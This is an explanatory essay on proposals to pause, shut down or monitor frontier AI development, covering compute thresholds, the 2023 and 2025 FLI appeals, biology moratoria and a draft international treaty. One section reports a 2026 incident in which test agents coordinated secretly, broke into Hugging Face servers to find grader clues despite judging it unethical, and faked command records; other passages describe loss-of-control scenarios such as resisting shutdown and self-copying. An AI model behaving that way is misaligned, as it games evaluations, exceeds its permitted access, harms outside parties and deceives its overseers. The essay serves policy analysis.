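# Moratoria, emergency shutdowns and compute monitoring for frontier AI: how they would work and where they could overreach

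## What is being restricted, and what to ask of any restriction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The line moves as models improve; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws it at systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. Since 2023 governments, researchers and some of the companies that build these models have proposed ways to stop the work, slow it or watch it. The proposals include moratoria, which halt a defined activity for a fixed time or until some condition holds. They also include limits on computing power, export controls on chips, waiting periods, and emergency shutdown powers, under which an official can order a company to stop training or running a model at once. (In American politics "moratorium" also names proposals to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws, which would halt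 regulation and leave AI development alone.)

Supporters of these measures fear harm so large that nobody could undo it. Opponents fear overreach, meaning a restriction that covers more than its stated risk justifies, especially if it limits speech, research or dissent. To weigh these concerns, readers need to know roughly how a company builds a frontier model, because whom a rule affects depends on the stage at which it applies.

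### Where a rule can act

Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, clean it, and feed it to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and over billions or trillions of examples the network learns patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

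Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes its tests. Next, the developer adds software around the model, such as a chat window, filters, and tools for browsing the web or running programs. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal with little supervision is an agent. Deployment means putting the finished system into use, either by the public or only inside the company. Inference means running a trained model.

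A law can apply at any of these points. It can control who buys chips, cap the size of a training run, require tests before deployment, or forbid a company to publish a model's weights. It can also restrict research on better algorithms, but then it begins to govern what scientists may study and publish.

A model is hard to contain once it has been trained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A government that ordered a company to delete a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival state that no copy survived. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Barnett, who works at the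 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours an international halt, concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before training rather than try to contain them later.

### Chips and compute thresholds

Many proposals begin with hardware because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that is easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to regulate hardware: large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, chips can be counted and their output measured, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that each was being used for something permitted, they could be confident that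 no dangerous project was running in secret.

Training computation is measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice, perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days; a hundred thousand perform 10²⁶ in the same time. Both totals have been used as compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known cases: the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

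A rule of this kind places no burden on most of the industry. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Governments want to limit danger, but FLOP measure only computation, and better algorithms keep weakening the link between the two. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years; at the fast end, that drop would take under seven months. Developers can also stay below a threshold by enlarging an existing model, reusing parts of one, or spending more computation on inference, when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes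 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. None of the threshold regimes it surveys imposes any duty tied to inference. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

A threshold can still work as a first filter. But to stay effective for years, it must be lowered repeatedly, and each cut brings in smaller firms and eventually universities. Barnett accepts that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too. A policy that starts by regulating a few large data centers can therefore end up regulating scientific papers, and much of the dispute about overreach concerns that expansion.

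### The dangers

The most familiar danger is that someone might misuse a capable model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also says it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold novices back. The evidence on hacking is firmer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Anthropic was using the model for defence, but the same skill would help an attacker.

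Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the argument for this risk starts with the difficulty of writing down a goal that captures what people want. A system more capable than its makers might pursue a badly specified goal, resist shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, and copy itself elsewhere. The Safety Report judged in early 2026 that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this, but noted that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use.

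Recursive self-improvement is AI systems building better AI systems, with people contributing less and less. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, in which a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase, while people still chose the problems. In one internal experiment, the company asked the model for a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and a second model judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So AI has taken over much of the labour of AI research but rather less of the judgement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's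 co-founder Jack Clark nevertheless puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. If that happens, restrictions on human researchers will be much less effective, and regulators will have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks that were impossible as specified. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

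Agents searching for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave one another messages in an internal software repository. About 1,200 of them did so, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about the program that would score their work. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical, but they joined it anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Investigators found faked records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials.

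According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff had advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

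The investigators acknowledge several limits. They spent six days at OpenAI working through an agreed list of questions, and the company could redact non-public information, though they report that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in the text. There was so much data that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not query the other, an unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. Their remit did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but METR had published evidence on that in May, documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

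OpenAI stressed that it had switched off some safeguards for the test and that its production guardrails would have caught the attack. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave it as a reason to slow down. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company could lose track of its own agents for days, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. A law that applies only when a product reaches the market would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

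### Acting before proof

Nobody can yet prove whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. Governments risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, and acting too late if they wait for proof, which the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". The case for acting early draws on environmental law. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration*, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed.

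*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this precautionary principle to AI. It acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human extinction, but argues that states have a duty under the right to life to regulate before the science is clear, because humanity might get only one chance to get it right. Barnett asks less of governments, and his argument is harder to dismiss. He argues that even governments that see no need for restraint today should keep the ability to impose it later, because some steps, such as releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse.

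The standard objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. Sunstein (2003) made this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* and argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one vivid danger and overlook the others.

Precautions can themselves cause deaths. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned fossil fuels instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. Extrapolating to the whole country, Neidell and colleagues estimate that these deaths probably exceeded the accident's own toll within four years. They put that toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation,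 which was also a protective measure, and a projected 130 from radiation.

The comparable harms from restricting AI would be delayed medical treatments and software flaws that nobody finds in time. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Some opponents reject the premise of restrictions altogether. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, for example, dismissed the fears behind a California safety bill as "speculative fiction".

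Defenders of precaution can reply that a delayed benefit still arrives, whereas extinction is final. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for a patient who dies during the delay. Also, if any chance of extinction outweighs every ordinary harm, the same argument justifies a ban of any breadth and length. It cannot help a legislator choose between a six-month wait for three companies and a licence for every university laboratory. Even someone who fully accepts the precautionary argument still has to examine the terms of each measure.

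### Five questions

Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those three questions apply to any restriction, as do two more that matter for overreach: exactly what is banned, and whether the ban can be challenged.

1. What triggers it? The trigger might be a date, a compute threshold, a failed test, an accident or an official's opinion. A number is easy to check but can drift away from the danger it stands for. An official's opinion can follow the danger more closely, and is easier to abuse.
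2. What exactly does it forbid? A ban on one enormous training run affects a few companies, while a ban on research that might contribute to such a run could affect thousands of people. Definitions do much of the work here. Superintelligence, for example, usually means AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but laws and proposals define it differently.
3. Who decides, and on what evidence? Most of the evidence sits inside the companies. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had unusual access, worked from data that OpenAI chose and supplied.
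4. Who can review the decision? A court might hear an appeal before an order takes effect, afterwards, or never. Timing matters most for emergency orders, which can do their damage before a judge has read the file.
5. How does it end? An exit condition is the event, date or finding that ends a restriction. A fixed date may come before the safety work is finished. A ban that lasts "until AI is safe" may never end, unless somebody has agreed beforehand on a test for safety and on who will run it.

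## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the two best-known public appeals to stop frontier AI development. In 2023 it asked for a pause of at least six months, and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date.

### What the two texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to start immediately, last at least six months, include every important developer and allow outsiders to verify it. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

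The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted developers to help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and write liability rules. That is a great deal for half a year, and nothing in the letter made the restart depend on finishing any of it. The only condition for restarting was that "at least" six months had passed, which left the end date open.

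FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of products already on sale could continue. It also described the target as models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter used "more powerful". The two descriptions would cover different models once better algorithms let a smaller model outperform a larger one. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders could not have applied a size limit precisely.

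The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which FLI released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable. It does not specify who should impose the prohibition, who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public buy-in.

The statement and FLI's press release define the central term, superintelligence, differently. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. AI could meet the second definition years before the first, and a law based on the second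 would cover far more research.

### Who signed, who declined and what followed

FLI's page for the 2023 letter lists 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. None of the major AI companies paused. O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Amodei now backs a slowdown but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023.

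Some people who feared AI also declined to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter deeply flawed and, though at first glad that it existed, later changed his mind. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if every such person had wanted a pause in 2023. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but committed them to no particular action.

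The signers of the 2025 statement include Mowshowitz, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. About 32,000 people had signed when Mowshowitz wrote, and FLI's site later showed 134,015 signatures.

Few employees of the companies that would have to stop signed the 2025 statement. FLI's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, none of them in corporate leadership. Nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The one chief executive who had was Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all major American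 developers without expecting them to sign. He hoped to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in".

Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll of Americans in which 64% agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because a person can dislike the lack of regulation and still want the technology. The relevant figure for the statement is 64%.

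No government adopted the prohibition, but more insiders began to talk about slowing down. In January 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, reported this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and urged Britain to lead the negotiations. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. "They don't want a pause," the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said of the signatories he had talked to, in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown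 after security scare* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign but said developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026) responded for FLI in *Statement* with more practical proposals than either open letter contains: licences before development and before release, liability for companies, criminal liability for executives, market exclusion for firms that fail basic safety requirements, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

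### When to pause

Six months after the 2023 letter, a group of forecasters, researchers and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated whether to pause it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarised their arguments in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. They had treated it as a compromise and signed to support some other policy.

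Their main complaint was that the pause would achieve little. Most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. Altman had said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. A pause on training that nobody is about to start places no burden on companies, and researchers learn nothing from it. If the pause did constrain companies, the most careful ones would be the most likely to comply, and their rivals would gain on them.

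Alexander uses the term "surgical pause" for a version meant to fix this. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a pause is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous. Its length should depend on the lead over competitors. If Western labs are about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, they can pause for slightly less than two years, use all of that time for safety work, and still build it first. A single leading company could even do this alone, by using up its own lead.

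The plan depends on knowing how far off the danger is and how far behind the rivals are, and nobody knows either. Alexander admits this, and says the plan's proponents would be very conservative about both. The events of 2026 suggest that people inside a company would find it hard to judge how far off the danger is. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged a run that OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop. People who plan to stop at the last safe moment would have to recognise that moment despite commercial pressure not to.

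The case for waiting also depends on researchers running short of useful work on the models they already have. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause in the debate, thought they would, and that theorising about AI before capable models existed had led the field into dead ends. The few safety researchers Alexander asked told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. He acknowledges that this is thin evidence, but it weakens the claim that an early pause would be wasted.

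Alexander also describes a "regulatory pause", which lasts until governments have built an agency that can examine new frontier models. This version at least ties the restart to something observable. He was eventually willing to consider either version, but a strong one only if other countries joined. "Pacing the Frontier" resembles the surgical pause but reverses the order of work, since its signatories want verification ready before anyone needs to stop. If a slowdown takes years to negotiate, preparation has to start long before the danger is plain, even for those who think the stop itself should come late.

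### The jump afterwards

Many opponents of a pause fear a "compute overhang". While companies were barred from training larger models, chip makers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers would use all these improvements at once. They would get a model far beyond anything they had studied, rather than a series of slightly better ones that they could test and repair along the way.

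How much more effective computation a company would have after a pause depends heavily on the pause's length. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 15% more after six months. Better algorithms, at the 3- to 60-fold yearly gains given earlier, would multiply that by 1.7 to 7.7. A company could therefore resume with roughly two to nine times the effective computation it could have bought at the start. This is less than a generation's jump, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 65 times as much training computation as GPT-3. Without a pause, the company would have reached the same point in those six months, but would have passed through some intermediate models on the way.

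Over a decade, though, better chips alone would give a factor of 16. Algorithms improving at the slow end of the range would give a factor of nearly 60,000, although research would probably slow if nobody could test ideas on large models.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps, but Belrose doubts that politics would allow it. She expects a partisan fight over ending a pause, with little connection to the state of safety research, and pressure for a sudden restart once countries outside the agreement begin to catch up. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a ten-year pause with no schedule for lifting the limit, but a weak one to a six-month pause.

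Delay is risky even if the restart goes well. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that civilisation without AI collapses or badly declines within a century at more than 50%, mainly because of engineered pandemics. Both figures are guesses, but anyone who thinks the second is even half right will want a pause to be short.

### Can anyone show safety without building the system?

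Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised the hardest objection to the 2025 statement in a debate with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said researchers can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building it, or large parts of it, and studying it in a constrained setting. A ban on building it would therefore stop them from gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban. If governments made an exception for one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball also considers dangerous.

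Ball had told critics earlier that he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply said "never", but the clause "until proven safe" troubled him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

Ball also doubted that legislators could define superintelligence. He described a system that has solved the open problems of mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and reasons about law better than any lawyer. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not expect it to pose the dangers Tegmark fears, but he thought a statute against superintelligence would probably forbid it.

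Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept, and leave each company to persuade independent experts that its system will not cause them. Regulators already do this with medicines. With nuclear reactors, he said, the builder must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. (His main example, thalidomide, supports him better than he realised. He said that it had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration had in fact refused to approve it, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries.)

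Ball replied that aviation regulators certify turbine blades and other parts against known standards, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. He said nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use a licensing agency to protect themselves, for instance by having it treat job losses as a safety matter.

Ball is right about the state of the science. Reactor engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have no comparable figures. But this hardly favours building, since the company that goes ahead cannot calculate the risk either. Mowshowitz sensibly holds that nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with other technologies.

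Ball's own route depends on the constrained setting. OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. But researchers know how such agents behave in groups because OpenAI ran them. Both points favour developing AI in stages and testing containment and control at each level of ability before anyone builds the next. Tegmark's licensing scheme would allow that, but a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus might not, depending on where "development" begins.

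Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, denies that it is so severe. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote in a comment that FLI published with it. He reads it as only asking companies to take proper precautions with a technology they themselves think could well wipe out humanity. This fairly describes the first condition, if "broad scientific consensus" means roughly what a drug regulator's panel means by adequate evidence. It doesn't describe the second, because a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would still be prohibited until the public wanted it, and drug companies don't need that kind of consent. There may be good democratic reasons to require public consent for a technology that would change everyone's life, but that requirement is separate from safety.

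### Three moratoria in biology

Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He puts the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests in the second. He thinks a pause on AI could easily become a lasting ban, because no one knows how to prove that a new system is safe. He fears that enforcing such a pause would eventually require a global police state.

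The pause on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent. By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

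About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these precautions binding on its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur. Some work on tumour viruses had to wait until the end of the decade, but the field as a whole hardly slowed. Bacteria were making human insulin in the laboratory by 1978, and American patients could get it from 1982.

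Asilomar is also a partial answer to Ball. Biologists could not show in advance that gene splicing was safe, so they began with weakened organisms and learned from them. It helped that few laboratories had the technique, that most of them depended on public grants, and that no company yet had billions of dollars at stake. Frontier AI also has few developers, but the other two conditions do not hold.

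The pause on gain-of-function research went less smoothly. These experiments make a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study how it might evolve. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The suspension affected 21 NIH projects. The agency later let ten proceed, and the others waited until December 2017, when officials replaced the suspension with case-by-case review.

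The original pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years, longer than "soon lifted" suggests. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. The original pause stopped federal grants but only asked privately funded scientists to hold off. For the scientists it covered, the definition of restricted research mattered as much as the length of the pause. That definition included several projects that aimed to infect mice with MERS so that researchers could test vaccines and treatments, and these projects were later exempted.

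With human cloning, the temporary measure became permanent. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off too. His bioethics commission advised Congress to outlaw the practice because it was not yet safe for the child, but to let the law expire after three to five years so that legislators would have to reconsider it. Congress never passed a ban, but dozens of other countries and some American states did, mostly without an expiry date. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child.

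Research related to the ban continued, more slowly in some places than in others. Scientists cloned cattle, dogs and eventually monkeys. Cloning human embryos for stem cells was harder, because several countries banned that too and the US government could not fund it. A team in Oregon first succeeded in 2013. By then Japanese researchers had found a way to make similar cells from ordinary skin, which removed much of the reason to clone embryos. A lasting ban required little sacrifice and met little resistance because few people wanted a cloned child and those who wanted stem cells had another source, whereas the buyers of superintelligence would be far more determined.

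A footnote to the 2023 letter lists the technologies that society had already "hit pause" on: human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. These are odd models for a six-month pause, because societies gave up most of them with no plan to resume. The list also omits the recombinant DNA moratorium, which best matches the letter's length and purpose. It would suit the 2025 statement better. The debate over cloning was at first about safety, where evidence could have changed minds, and later about whether people approved. The 2025 statement makes public approval a condition from the start by demanding "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition on superintelligence is lifted.

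## A draft treaty to halt frontier training and research

The *Statement on Superintelligence* left open who would impose the prohibition and how anyone would enforce it. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offered one answer, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it, including Barnett, who went on to write *The Closing Window*. They call their numbers guesses and concede that no government was close to signing. But readers can see from a full treaty text whom a prohibition would bind and what its downsides would be, which is hard to do with an open letter.

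### Limits on training and chips

Article I commits each member country not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for this ability before it is trained, so under the same article, anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

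Article IV sets those limits by the amount of computation.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the treaty's agency grants an exemption |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, with the same exception |

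The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about three times the limit to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could go on using those models, since many of their weights are public.

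Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP face the strictest approval requirements. The developer must open all its training code and data to the agency, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom can refuse. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. An H100 commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so renting 16 for a week would cost less than $10,000. A university department in Brazil could therefore need a Chinese official's consent for an experiment that an ordinary research grant would cover.

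Article V requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Governments get 120 days to find these clusters, list them and gather them together. Large data centers stay where they are, in private hands. Smaller clusters may have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

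Few individuals own that much hardware, as Scher and colleagues point out. But the limit is based on computing power and memory rather than the number of chips, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. A single server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips already exceeds it. Every supercomputer does too, including those that universities use for weather and physics.

Articles VI and VII extend the supervision to chip factories and to the work done on declared chips, through inspectors, cameras and power meters. If inspectors cannot determine what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. The next section examines whether such monitoring would catch a forbidden run.

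Most users would notice little at first. Companies could keep running existing chatbots, and developers could keep building specialised systems for medicine, industry or self-driving cars, including some above the 10²⁴ limit with the agency's permission. But companies would stop releasing better general-purpose models, potentially for decades.

The United States and China run the arrangement. At first they are the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work (Article III). They can also amend the treaty for every member, while other countries may only make recommendations (Article XIV). In urgent cases the agency's director can change the limits on training, chips or research for up to 30 days without prior approval. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power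 by noting that most frontier development happens in the two countries and estimating that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

### Outsiders and enforcement

Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Sales of other processors to those countries would need the agency's authorisation if the processors were made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule would cover the chips in practically every current phone and laptop. Outside countries could still rent AI computing, under monitoring, from data centers in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too.

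The draft treaty is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also trades access to a technology for inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues consider that record inadequate for superintelligence because they think one failure anywhere could kill everyone.

Enforcement starts with a complaint. The accused country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then order an inspection, and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

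The draft treaty allows members to launch cyberattacks on AI projects, seize chips, and carry out military strikes on data centers. They must first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. A member with "credible evidence" may act alone against another member or a non-member, without waiting for the Council, and the other members promise not to retaliate. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat is gone. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

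All this would work poorly against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Inspections need consensus on the Council, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and the treaty obliges the agency to share everything it learns with them. But if those services found a secret project, the remaining remedies would be sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed superpower.

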